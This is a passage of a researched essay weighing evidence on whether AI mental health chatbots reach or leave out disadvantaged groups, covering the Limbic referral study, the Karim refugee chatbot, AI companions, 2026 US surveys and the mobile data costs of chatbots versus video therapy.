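Habicht and colleagues, who work at Limbic, published a study of the chatbot in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Their paper, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, describes the barriers they set out to remove: stigma, people's doubts about whether they need treatment, and opening hours that clash with work. According to the Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, the team compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not, using data on about 129,400 patients from the three months before and the three months after launch. The team matched the services on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting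 times, and chose only comparison services that took referrals through an ordinary online form.

| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +17.5% (30,690 to 36,070) | +6.0% (30,425 to 32,240) |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | -5% |

Habicht and colleagues reported the overall rise as 15%, but the counts show a rise of 17.5%. Dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one would give 15%, which may explain the difference. If the chatbot services had grown only as fast as the comparison services, they would have had about 3,500 fewer referrals, or roughly 250 per service over three months. A summary in the database of INAHTA, an international network of health technology assessment agencies, gives an odds ratio of 1.10 for all patients and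 1.29 for Asian patients, both close to what the figures in the table imply.

Limbic advertises the results as "massive gains in self-referrals amongst underserved populations". The gains for Asian and Black patients are large and hard to dismiss. The 179% rise for non-binary people is less informative, because in such a small group a modest number of extra referrals can produce a large percentage increase. The study also provides little information about homeless people, refugees, older people or people on low incomes. Some people in these groups belong to ethnic minorities, but a rise in referrals from Black patients could come entirely from people with jobs, homes and good phones.

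The study compared the chatbot with an online form, which limits the conclusion further. Patients needed a device and a connection for either one, so the study shows that a chatbot brings in more of the people who reach the website, but it can't show what happens to those who never do. Sin notes that more than two-thirds of referrals to the service are already online self-referrals, and that those who can't or won't refer themselves that way include the most marginalised people.

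The services also chose whether to adopt the chatbot. Those that did may have been keener to attract new patients and advertised more, and matching on past referrals can't rule this out.

It is unclear why the chatbot worked better than the form. Habicht and colleagues analysed 42,332 comments that patients left after referring themselves. People from gender minorities more often mentioned the absence of a human, and Asian and Black patients more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. But the comments averaged only 51 characters, and Sin notes that the ordinary form involved no human either, so the absence of a human can't by itself explain the difference. Sin suggests that the chatbot's encouraging prompts kept people going through a long list of difficult questions. In a separate randomised experiment, people rated the chatbot above both a standard form and an interactive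 chatbot without AI, but they were only imagining that they needed a referral.

Waiting times did not rise significantly compared with the other services, and the number of clinical assessments did not fall. But three months is a short time for a queue to build up, and Sin warns that extra referrals may move the bottleneck to a later stage. The published results don't show whether the additional Asian, Black and non-binary patients went on to have therapy or got better.

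No one seems to have repeated the comparison of referral numbers since. The main later assessment is NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025), which covers Limbic Access and a similar tool from Wysa. NICE's *Recommendations* allow the NHS to use both for three years while the companies gather more evidence. The committee found that most of the evidence came from the companies or from studies with mostly company-affiliated authors, and that few studies had a comparison group. Its clinical experts said referrals from ethnic minorities had risen since services introduced such tools, but the committee's account gives no new figures for this.

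NICE wants the companies to collect evidence on the quality of the information, effects on clinical decisions, time saved, costs and user feedback. The list does not include which groups refer themselves, so in three years it may still be unclear whether the chatbots reach people who were left out.

A later study in Talking Therapies covers a different kind of tool, an AI program that patients used alongside group therapy with a human therapist. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* reports that 150 of the 244 patients offered the tool used it. Engagement with the materials among those 150 fell from 79% in the first week to 19% in the sixth. About 63% of White patients took up the tool, compared with about half of the 34 or so others. This reverses the pattern in the referral study, but with so few patients in the second group,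 the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where the two views part

The two predictions differ mainly on which obstacle stops people from getting help. If it is the lack of a phone, data or skills, chatbots will miss the same people as video therapy did. If it is the lack of a clinician, the price of therapy or the fear of judgement, chatbots could reach many of them. One person can face all of these obstacles, so it matters how many people in each group have a working smartphone but no therapist. Good evidence would include the share of chatbot users who have never had any other care, and a comparison of chatbot use among equally distressed people with different incomes or housing.

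The two sides also compare chatbots with different alternatives. A chatbot may benefit someone who would otherwise have had no help at all, but someone who would otherwise have had a weekly call from a nurse may be worse off with one.

Whether other ways to refer remain available depends more on what services decide than on the technology. NICE's committee heard that older people, people who speak English as an additional language and people in insecure housing might struggle with the referral chatbots or avoid them. It still concluded that the chatbots were unlikely to disadvantage anyone if services kept several ways to refer. Supporters of both views could accept that conclusion but would disagree about how likely services are to keep those other routes, particularly since the chatbots' licences come out of the same core NHS funding as everything else.

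Chatbots could reach many excluded people and still widen the gap. Suppose that nobody uses a chatbot for support at first, and then 20% of people on low incomes and 40% of better-off people start. A fifth of the poorer group now has something it lacked, but the better-off group is 20 percentage points ahead. The wider-reach view would then be right about the number of people reached, and the carry-over view about who gains most.

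## The view that people given a chatbot in place of a clinician bear the cost

The carry-over and wider-reach views are about who uses a chatbot. The replacement view holds that a person can use a chatbot every day and still lose out, because she was given it while someone more advantaged got a clinician.

The view combines a claim about fairness, that disadvantaged people get a lesser service than others with the same distress, with a claim about harm, that the chatbot leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The first can be true without the second. A refugee who had no care and is given a mediocre chatbot may be better off than before but still worse served than an American with a therapist.

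### Karim and Tess

In March 2016 a Silicon Valley start-up called X2AI, now Cass, launched Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. People wrote to it in Arabic by SMS or Facebook Messenger. The media scholar Mirca Madianou opens *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (2021), her critique of chatbots in humanitarian aid, with this case. She reports that X2AI piloted Karim on 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys", when Lebanon had more than a million Syrian refugees. X2AI's partners were Field Innovation Team, a non-profit that uses technology in disaster recovery, and Singularity University, a business incubator and consultancy.

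The pilot had trouble with language. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2024) cites Field Innovation Team's own report, which attributes the trouble to the many dialects of Arabic. Instead of relying on standard Arabic and Google Translate, the team hired Syrians to adapt the text to the Damascus dialect. This was a sensible fix, and the only time in these accounts that Syrians helped make the program.

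X2AI presented Karim as a "friend", not as therapy. Yet *Meet the chatbots doing your job*, a 2018 article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, describes the intended users as refugees with post-traumatic stress. The label matters because a friend does not have a clinician's professional duties. It is unclear who would have had to act if a user had written that he wanted to die.

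Karim was a "pared down" version of Tess, X2AI's chatbot for depression and anxiety. Madianou writes that Tess supplemented a human therapist in the United States, whereas X2AI released Karim without making any therapists available. She asks why American users needed trained therapists and refugees, whose problems might be more acute after a war, did not. Tess was also tested in a small trial with 75 students, while Pozzi and De Proost found no empirical test of Karim.

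The contrast is less certain than it appears. Madianou's source for how Tess worked is X2AI's own website, which describes what the company intended. Some American users may have had no therapist either. Between 2016 and 2020 she interviewed 45 aid officials, donors, developers, consultants and others in the field, but not people who had used Karim. Her figure of 60 comes from a magazine article.

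The chatbots she tried herself were aid agencies' information services. In December 2020 a World Food Programme bot for refugee camps in Kenya told her the next cash payment would arrive on 27 May. When she asked why two neighbouring camps received different amounts, it replied that it did not understand. These exchanges show how poorly humanitarian chatbots of the time handled conversation, but they are only indirect evidence about Karim.

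So a company tried a more limited version of its product on people who had probably suffered more, apparently with less supervision. Neither Madianou nor Pozzi and De Proost present evidence that any of the 60 people was harmed or got better. They also don't establish what help those people would have had without Karim.

Madianou argues that X2AI gained from the pilot regardless of how the users fared. The company got feature articles in *The Guardian* and *The New Yorker*, publicity that its other products might never have attracted. One of her interviewees described humanitarian work as a way for technology companies to create headlines. A pilot can benefit the company even if it does nothing for refugees, which gives companies a reason to experiment on people with little power to refuse. Madianou compares this to the testing of new science in former colonies.

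### Participatory injustice

Pozzi and De Proost, who work on the philosophy and ethics of technology, accept that therapists are scarce and that sharing out help more widely is a matter of justice. Their objection concerns epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. Her examples include disbelieving someone out of prejudice and leaving a marginalised group without the concepts to describe its own experience.

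Another philosopher, Christopher Hookway, pointed out that people can suffer this kind of wrong without anyone doubting their word. He imagined a teacher who willingly answers pupils' requests for information but ignores a pupil's question when it is meant as a contribution to the discussion. The pupil is excluded from a shared inquiry and may eventually stop asking questions. Pozzi and De Proost call this participatory injustice.

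Pozzi and De Proost argue that therapy is also a shared inquiry, in which a patient forms ideas about why she feels as she does, tests them with the therapist and sometimes gives up a belief that has been hurting her. The chatbot Karim grew out of an American product for mild depression and anxiety, with Western assumptions about how therapy works. A Syrian refugee whose distress did not fit those assumptions had little chance of explaining herself, so the program treated her as a source of information about her own case rather than as a participant in the inquiry. They conclude that the shortage of therapists does not justify treating patients this way.

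They have little direct evidence that Karim worked this way. They support the claim that chatbots leave no room for participation by quoting one of Madianou's interviewees, who was talking about services that push out information, such as a bot that answered refugees' practical questions. When they compare the refugees with Hookway's pupil, they write that "one could imagine" such a scenario. They attribute prejudice to the company without testimony from anyone who built or used Karim.

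The argument also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Compared with a good therapist, Karim left out most of what makes therapy work. But a refugee with no therapist had no shared inquiry from which a chatbot could exclude her. To show that the chatbot itself wronged her, Pozzi and De Proost would need to show that it left her less able to make sense of her situation than she was before. Hookway's example of the pupil suggests how this could happen. Someone who tries several times to describe what happened to her, and gets a stock reply each time, might decide that nobody will understand and stop looking for help. This is plausible, but Pozzi and De Proost don't test it.

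Pozzi and De Proost propose designing chatbots around what users can actually do with them, an approach called Capability Sensitive Design. It draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of abilities that everyone needs for a decent life, including the ability to think and imagine. Developers would have to ask what stops a refugee from using the chatbot to understand herself. Pozzi and De Proost name two obstacles, the assumptions that users are there to be informed and that Western therapy suits everyone. They leave it to others to turn this approach into design rules.

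### What language models change

The most outdated premise is that a chatbot can offer only a limited set of answers. With a language model, a user can tell a long story, propose an explanation, hear an objection and correct a misunderstanding, which covers much of what Pozzi and De Proost say Karim's users could not do. Trials would have to test whether the model does this well, for instance by questioning a harmful belief instead of going along with it.

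The dialect problem has eased too. In Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI literacy for those who are on the ground is key*, a native Arabic-speaking aid worker in Lebanon rates DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as the best in Arabic, with even the dialect "on point". ChatGPT's speech feature did less well, answering in a Jordanian accent and missing some of the dialect. This is one person's impression from using AI for work, not for talking about trauma. The aid worker still prefers to use AI in English, where the quality is much better, but a refugee who speaks only Arabic doesn't have that choice.

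Better Arabic doesn't remove the problem of cultural differences. Madianou argues that people express emotions such as shame differently across cultures, so a good translation can still miss what a person means. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, extends her criticism to general-purpose chatbots, arguing that their training data come overwhelmingly from white men in richer countries. The criticism is weaker for these chatbots than it was for Karim, because a user can now explain her background and the model can adjust. But she has to know that she needs to, and she may have gone to the chatbot because she was tired of explaining.

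The complaint about Karim's supervision applies equally to a language model that nobody monitors, however well it writes. One of Madianou's interviewees wanted a human available "who can step in", and doubted that agencies which had adopted chatbots to save money would pay for one. More fluent chatbots may make this worse, because agencies can more easily persuade themselves that they need no human backup. Refugees are also no closer to the design process. Madianou saw none at the hackathons she attended, and OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for traumatised people in Lebanon.

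Pozzi and De Proost also draw on a common view among philosophers that only persons can give testimony. If a program can't recognise anyone as a fellow inquirer, technical progress won't change that. But this argument would apply equally to a wealthy person's chatbot or to a self-help book, and few people think a self-help book wrongs its reader. If there is a wrong here, it more likely lies in the decision to give one person a book and another a therapist. That is the fairness claim again, and it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge.

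### AI companions and people with few ties

Companies now sell AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, to millions of people. Three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) that these products benefit some people and harm others. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), a blog post summarising the paper, it presents a framework based on existing research rather than a new experiment.

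On this view, someone with close family and friends tends to use a companion chatbot as an extra, perhaps to rehearse a difficult conversation. Someone who is lonely, or who has little access to mental health care, is more likely to use it as a substitute for people. She then gets less practice at dealing with others, so her social skills may decline, which makes human company harder to find and the chatbot more attractive. Zhang, Zhang and Liu call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

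They also borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weak spots in several layers of protection line up. They consider regulation the weakest layer, because most countries treat companions as ordinary consumer apps. They want governments to require protocols for users in crisis and limits on features that manipulate users' emotions to keep them talking.

The same phrase appeared in research on the early internet. In 2002 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. But unlike an online chat room in 2002, a companion app may not connect its users with other people.

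Some recent findings fit the argument. Stanford University (2026) reported that Character.AI users with few offline ties felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. Researchers from the same lab had earlier surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the site. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship, and people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. The survey can't show which came first, since unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion.

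Applying this to homeless people, refugees, older adults or people in poverty requires a further step, because people with little money don't necessarily have few friends. A refugee may have no access to a psychologist but live among a large extended family, while a well-off widower may have a good doctor and nobody to talk to. Under the Singapore argument, the widower would be expected to fare worse. The argument applies to disadvantaged groups mainly where isolation and lack of care occur together, as they often do for people living on the street.

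### "Nothing else was available"

Defenders of chatbots can answer that most of these people were never going to get a clinician. Pozzi and De Proost themselves cite an estimate of about four psychiatrists for every 100,000 people worldwide, and about one in most low- and middle-income countries. The BACP article made the same point about Karim, describing chatbots as reaching groups that may have no other access to support. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Critics who would have withheld the app until a therapist was available need to explain what these students should have done in the meantime.

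In GSMA's *In conversation with Solidarités International*, the aid agency says that using a bot to answer general questions from refugees in Lebanon lets it direct its limited staff to those with the most pressing needs. If a mental health service used a chatbot this way, the people in the worst state would get more time with a human, the reverse of what the replacement view predicts. However, the agency is describing its own product, and answering a question about aid is much easier than treating trauma.

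The reply is strong against the harm claim if there really was nothing else and the chatbot does no damage, but neither can be assumed. A chatbot that misses a suicidal message, or persuades someone that her problems don't need a doctor, could be worse than nothing. And the lack of alternatives is partly the result of funding decisions. Harroe (2026), who heads the British suicide-prevention charity Harmless, makes this point in *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*. She agrees that people turn to chatbots because human support is missing, and notes that "the chatbot is still awake at 3am". But she treats the missing support as the failure that needs fixing, which is as much a reason to fund drop-in centres as to accept the chatbot.

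The reply also does not rebut the fairness claim, because a chatbot can be the best option a person has even when it is unfair that she has no better one. Over time, the chatbot may also make that situation harder to change. A health ministry that counts chatbot users as people receiving support will record less unmet need and have less reason to train therapists for them. The defender's premise that no clinician was coming would then be true partly because of the chatbot.

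An experiment could test much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people who have no clinician to get a chatbot, a chatbot plus regular calls from a health worker, or no new support. They would need to follow everyone for a year or more and record who eventually saw a clinician as well as who felt better. The defenders would be right about harm if the chatbot-only group improved and saw clinicians as often as the people given nothing, while the critics would be right if that group improved for a month and then dropped off waiting lists without being well.

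In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, an effect that lasted for at least two weeks after they went back to AI, and they met more people in person. Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most had mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, so the result concerns everyday contact rather than therapy. They also had people to ask, whereas someone whose only confidant is a chatbot might gain nothing from giving it up. Taking it away from her for an experiment would be hard to justify, so it makes more sense to randomise who is offered a chatbot.

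A trial of individuals would not show how chatbots affect budgets. To measure that, researchers would have to follow whole services as they introduce chatbots at different dates, and compare the hours of clinicians' time that low-income patients receive before and after. To test the fairness claim, they would also have to compare the incomes of people whose chatbot is backed by a clinician with the incomes of people whose chatbot is not. If anyone had collected these figures for X2AI, they could have shown whether Tess's users in America had the therapists that Karim's users lacked.

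## Who turns to chatbots for mental health

The carry-over view predicts that people who use chatbots for mental health will mostly be young and well off, while the wider-reach view predicts heavy use among people with poor access to care. American surveys from 2026 support both predictions, but for different groups.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 16% had sought information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year. The figure was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among insured people. It was also higher among Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) than among White adults (12%), and higher among adults under 30 (28%) than among those aged 50 or over (8%).

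"Information or advice" included several uses. Of all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, 11% had asked for advice or coping skills, and 10% had compared treatments. The use closest to first-line support was talking through personal concerns as if with a companion, which 9% had done. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different question, with 10% of adults ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults for it from 17 to 23 February.

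The poll that seems to contradict KFF is a later one by Pew. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. They asked chatbot users whether they ever used them for eight "health and medical reasons", which Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists in full:

- working out what is causing symptoms
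- understanding lab results
- deciding whether to see a doctor
- learning about treatments
- learning more about a diagnosis
- getting health information at little or no cost
- getting it quickly
- getting information they are uncomfortable talking about

Thirty-four percent of adults used chatbots for at least one of the eight purposes, none of which mentions mental health. The breakdown by income in Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely* shows the opposite pattern from KFF's breakdown by insurance.

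| Survey and question | Groups compared | Rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: AI for mental health information or advice, past year | Uninsured and insured | 30% and 14% | 2.1 |
| | Black and White | 21% and 12% | 1.8 |
| | Hispanic and White | 19% and 12% | 1.6 |
| | Aged 50 or over and under 30 | 8% and 28% | 0.3 |
| Pew: chatbots for any of eight health reasons, ever | Lower and upper income | 28% and 48% | 0.6 |
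| | High school or less and college graduates | 23% and 44% | 0.5 |
| | Aged 65 or over and under 30 | 17% and 44% | 0.4 |

### Why both polls can be right

Pew's list partly measures how much contact people have with doctors. Someone can only ask a chatbot to explain a lab result or a diagnosis if a doctor has ordered the test or made the diagnosis, and people with money and good insurance see doctors more. KFF's question about mental health doesn't depend on having seen a doctor. KFF also asked about physical health and found no difference by insurance or by race. When the two kinds of use are combined, the gap in KFF's poll shrinks, with 40% of uninsured people and 31% of insured people using AI, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. Uninsured people's heavier use of AI for health is therefore concentrated in mental health.

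Much of the income gap Pew found in asking chatbots about health also reflects a gap in using chatbots at all. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots for any purpose, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. Dividing the June health figures by these suggests that about 68% of lower-income chatbot users ask about health, compared with about 73% of upper-income users. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys, but overall chatbot use barely changed between them (49% and 51%). Among lower-income adults, 20% had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

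Insurance status is also an imperfect guide to income. In KFF's poll, 12% of adults were uninsured, but about a third had a family income below $40,000. Even if every uninsured person were in that third, nearly two-thirds of low-income adults would still have insurance, often through Medicaid, the government programme for people on low incomes. A high rate of use among the uninsured therefore doesn't mean a high rate among poor people in general. KFF's report breaks down mental health use by age, race and insurance but not by income, so it doesn't show whether the rate is also high among low-income adults.

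Age can explain only a small part of the gap between insured and uninsured people. As KFF points out, age does affect the comparison, because nearly all Americans over 65 have insurance through the government's Medicare programme and few of them use chatbots, which lowers the insured average. But KFF's rates for each age group imply a rate of roughly 18% for all adults under 65, compared with 30% for uninsured people. Even if every uninsured person were under 30, age alone would predict only 28%.

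KFF's tables imply that the poll included only 182 uninsured people. A group that size has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true figure for uninsured people could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-fifths. The lower end would still be above the 14% for insured people, but the ratio of 2.1 is only approximate. Uninsured people may also be in more distress than insured people, which would raise their use of any help they could get. KFF did not compare people with similar levels of distress.

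A later poll casts doubt on the income gap. In May, KFF asked 2,480 adults how often they used AI tools for health information, and 29% said at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share was about three in ten across income and education groups, although KFF's summary describes AI users as tending to have higher incomes. The results may differ from Pew's partly because KFF asked about regular use and Pew asked about any use. KFF also recruited about a fifth of its sample by randomly dialling prepaid phone numbers, which reaches some people without a contract or a stable address.

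### How many users have no other care

Most people who used AI for mental health in KFF's poll have insurance, although uninsured people were more likely to use it. Thirty percent of uninsured adults used AI for mental health, but they are only 12% of all adults, so they make up a little under a quarter of users. Insurance does not guarantee access to a therapist, and 42% of all users went on to see a professional.

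The reasons people give suggest a similar mix. KFF asked everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health about their major reasons. The most common was wanting a quick answer, at 65%. Another 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason.

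HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults conducted between October and December 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to. The view that chatbots widen the reach of support depends mainly on the second group, because people in the first could pay for a visit but choose not to.

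There is more support for the idea that chatbots help people avoid shame. Pew found that 35% of chatbot users, or 18% of all adults, used them for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. That information could be about a rash or about depression, and Pew did not ask whether these people would otherwise have spoken to a clinician. But more people gave this reason than told KFF that they could not afford or could not get a doctor, so embarrassment may be a barrier at least as often as money.

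### Older people

Both organisations found that older people use chatbots much less, and the gap is widest for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the February figures at 20% of adults under 30, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those aged 65 or over.

Older people are less likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support partly because most of them don't use chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues found that 23% of people aged 65 or over used one, compared with 66% of adults under 30. Three in ten of the older group had heard nothing about chatbots, and only 6% were very or extremely confident in using them. But dividing the emotional support figures by overall use suggests that about 30% of chatbot users under 30 turn to them for emotional support, compared with about 9% of users aged 65 or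 over. Teaching older people to use ChatGPT would therefore probably not close the gap.

The age gap in chatbot use is also much larger than the one in psychotherapy. In 2021, young American adults were about 2.4 times as likely as seniors to have it. The two gaps are not directly comparable, since asking a chatbot for advice once is a far smaller step than going to therapy. Still, a service that moved older patients from a therapist to a chatbot would be giving them something that almost no one their age currently chooses.

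It is less clear whether older people are shut out or not interested. Among people of all ages who don't use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third said they did not know how to use them. Some people may say they are uninterested rather than admit they don't know how. People who have never been shown what a chatbot does also have little basis for being interested in one.

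### Young people and people in distress

Harvard health policy researcher Hao Yu said in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who use AI for mental health problems had risen from one in eight to almost one in five in a year. The latest survey had 1,727 participants. Girls and young women used AI more than boys and young men, and older participants used it more than younger ones. Most users had not told a parent or a doctor about it. Yu thinks chatbots could help in rural areas with few clinicians, and notes that only about half of those with mental health needs get treatment.

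Young people had the largest gains in psychotherapy while it was moving online, so their heavy use of chatbots fits the carry-over view. But some young people are poor, uninsured or unable to get an appointment. In KFF's poll, 38% of people under 30 who used AI for health said a major reason for doing so was lacking a provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. Chatbots can reach many young people who lack care while leaving out most older people who lack it.

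People in distress seem more likely to use AI. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who consulted AI about their health had 1.52 times the odds of screening positive for anxiety, and 1.46 times the odds for depression, compared with those who didn't. Their questions could be about any kind of health, and the study can't show whether distress led people to use AI or AI use led to distress.

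In an Israeli survey, Dorit Hadar Shoval questioned 584 adults who already used generative AI. Gawel (2026) covers the study in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% among those in severe distress on a standard questionnaire. Distress predicted this use better than any other factor measured, including how secure people felt in close relationships. Blizovsky (2026) notes in the Hebrew-language science magazine Hayadan that the survey counted anyone who had used AI this way even once.

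The 47% figure covers only severely distressed people who were already using AI, not everyone in severe distress. If, for example, half of all severely distressed people use AI tools, then fewer than a quarter of the whole group have sought emotional support from one. The real proportion could be lower among people with severe mental illness, since about a quarter of the patients with psychosis in the East London survey had not used the internet for three months. The Israeli study shows that distressed AI users are more likely to turn to chatbots for support, but by design it can't show whether distressed people are more or less likely than others to use AI.

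### Whom the surveys miss

None of these surveys gives a figure for homeless people or refugees, the two groups about whom the predictions differ most. Because of how pollsters recruit people, such surveys probably couldn't produce one.

Pew recruits its panel by posting letters to a random sample of home addresses, and one adult in each household can join. Kikuchi and colleagues cite an estimate that the postal list covers 90% to 98% of the population. People sleeping on the street, in cars or on friends' sofas are likely to be missing from the list or to live at an address where the letter never reaches them. The survey also excludes people in institutions such as prisons, nursing homes and long-stay hospitals.

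Most of those who do receive a letter never take part. Of the households invited, 12% answered the first survey, 74% of those people agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active in June, and 86% of the active members invited to the survey completed it, for an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, race, how often people use the internet and other characteristics. This can correct for the low response rate, but only if the people who answer resemble those who don't within each of these categories. A poor man who fills in online questionnaires for gift cards may well be more comfortable with technology than a poor man of the same age who doesn't. If so, Pew's figures overstate chatbot use among poor and older people, and the real gap is wider.

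KFF's recruitment is better suited to reaching people on low incomes. In the March poll, 324 of the 1,343 respondents were recruited by randomly dialling prepaid phone numbers, which people with little money or no fixed address often have. Interviewers spoke to 142 of them by phone, so they did not need an internet connection. Some were probably homeless, but KFF's tables have no housing category. This method can't reach someone whose phone is lost, stolen or out of service.

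Language also limits who takes part in these surveys. KFF and Pew interviewed only in English and Spanish, so a refugee who speaks only Arabic or Dari could not take part. KFF completed just 75 interviews in Spanish, so its figure of 19% for Hispanic adults comes largely from people comfortable enough in English to choose it. Pew's June survey found that 56% of Asian adults use chatbots for health, which could misrepresent immigrants in the same way. Kikuchi and colleagues warn that this sample consists mainly of English speakers.

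Pew's "lower income" category is also broad. It includes three-person households earning up to about $51,900 a year, while the older people interviewed in Oakland had a median income of just under $12,000. An average for the whole category can't show whether the poorest people in it use chatbots as much as those near the top.

These gaps could hide heavy use as well as low use. A homeless person with a phone, a lot of free time and no therapist might talk to a chatbot more than most people in Pew's panel. To find out, researchers would have to go to hostels, day centres and refugee services, ask people in their own languages about chatbot use, and include a short questionnaire on distress. They would also need to include people without phones, because a survey of phone owners would repeat the problem with the Israeli figure.

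### Which prediction fits which group

The carry-over view is right about older people's use of chatbots. Older people who missed video appointments could often use the phone instead, but these surveys give no evidence that they are taking up chatbots in the same way.

Among uninsured Americans, the evidence better fits the view that chatbots reach people whom online therapy has missed. Their use of psychotherapy did not grow significantly as it moved online, yet they use chatbots for mental health about twice as much as insured people do. The pattern is similar for Black adults. A review of telehealth for mental health and addiction found that Black people used it less, whereas KFF found that they used AI for mental health more than White people. General enthusiasm for chatbots does not explain their greater use of AI for mental health, since their overall chatbot use is almost the same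 as White people's in Gottfried and colleagues' figures (49% and 46%). The pattern probably also holds for Hispanic adults, at least those who speak English well.

The finding about uninsured people may not apply in Britain, where the NHS covers everyone and a patient without a therapist is more likely to be on a waiting list than unable to pay. The nearest British equivalent would compare people on a waiting list with equally distressed people already in treatment.

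Neither prediction fully fits people on low incomes. They are less likely to use a chatbot at all, as the carry-over view expects, but those who do are almost as likely as richer users to ask it about health. If awareness and access keep spreading, the gap could therefore shrink without changes to the chatbots. This may already be happening, since KFF found that monthly use for health is about level across income groups, although that finding doesn't separate out mental health.

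The surveys support neither prediction for homeless people or refugees. Both are still based on what is known about these groups' phones, their languages and the care they can't get.

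## Phones, data and accounts

A chatbot uses much less mobile data than a video appointment and needs no camera. But it doesn't help someone whose phone is missing or flat, and it has requirements that a clinic doesn't. The best evidence on how much equipment matters comes from the United States, where the veterans' health service lent out tablets on a large scale.

### Cameras and data

In the East London survey, Wright and colleagues found that 14.3% of people who went online daily had no web camera, and the share was higher among people who went online less often. But the question was about a camera "on my computer", and most respondents went online on their own smartphones, so some of the 14.3% could presumably have used their phone's camera.

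Video can also run up mobile data charges, so NHS England's *Frequently asked questions about video consultations* advises patients to use Wi-Fi where they can. NHS Scotland estimates that a 20-minute video appointment uses about 230 MB on a mobile device and 450 MB on a computer. At those rates, a 50-minute therapy session would use 575 MB on a phone and 1,125 MB on a computer. The phone figure looks reasonable, since Healthdirect Australia's *Network and Bandwidth* gives a maximum of 450 MB for a 30-minute call, equivalent to 750 MB for 50 minutes. A slow connection would use less data, but the picture would be worse.

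Typed conversation uses very little data. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7.59 kB for a prompt and its reply, so one exchange a minute for 50 minutes would use about 0.4 MB. Real use is heavier, because the study measured messages passing between programs, and the apps and web pages people use load other things too. *MINT* (2026), a study of AI network traffic, found that ChatGPT's web page opened several connections at once and made extra exchanges for the same prompt. The table below therefore allows 50 times the measured amount, which is probably generous.

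The table's voice chat figures are based on an assumed audio rate of 64 kilobits a second in each direction, the rate of a traditional digital phone line. The last column shows how many sessions would fit into a hypothetical prepaid plan with 1 GB a month.

| 50 minutes of | Approximate data | Sessions in 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Video appointment on a computer | 1,125 MB | 0 |
| Video appointment on a phone | 575 MB | 1 |
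| Voice chat with a chatbot | 48 MB | 20 |
| Text chat with a chatbot | 19 MB | 52 |

Someone on this plan couldn't have weekly video therapy without Wi-Fi, since four sessions would use 2.3 GB. But typing to a chatbot for 50 minutes every day for a month would use only about as much data as one video appointment.

This advantage depends on who pays for the data. In 2020 the British mobile network Three stopped counting NHS video appointments towards customers' data allowances, so even people with no data left could attend. The American veterans' service made similar deals with some phone companies to reduce fees. Under such a deal, a video appointment can cost the patient less than a chatbot. A smaller bill also doesn't help someone like the mother in Namata's interviews, who put food before phone credit.

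### Lost, stolen and uncharged phones

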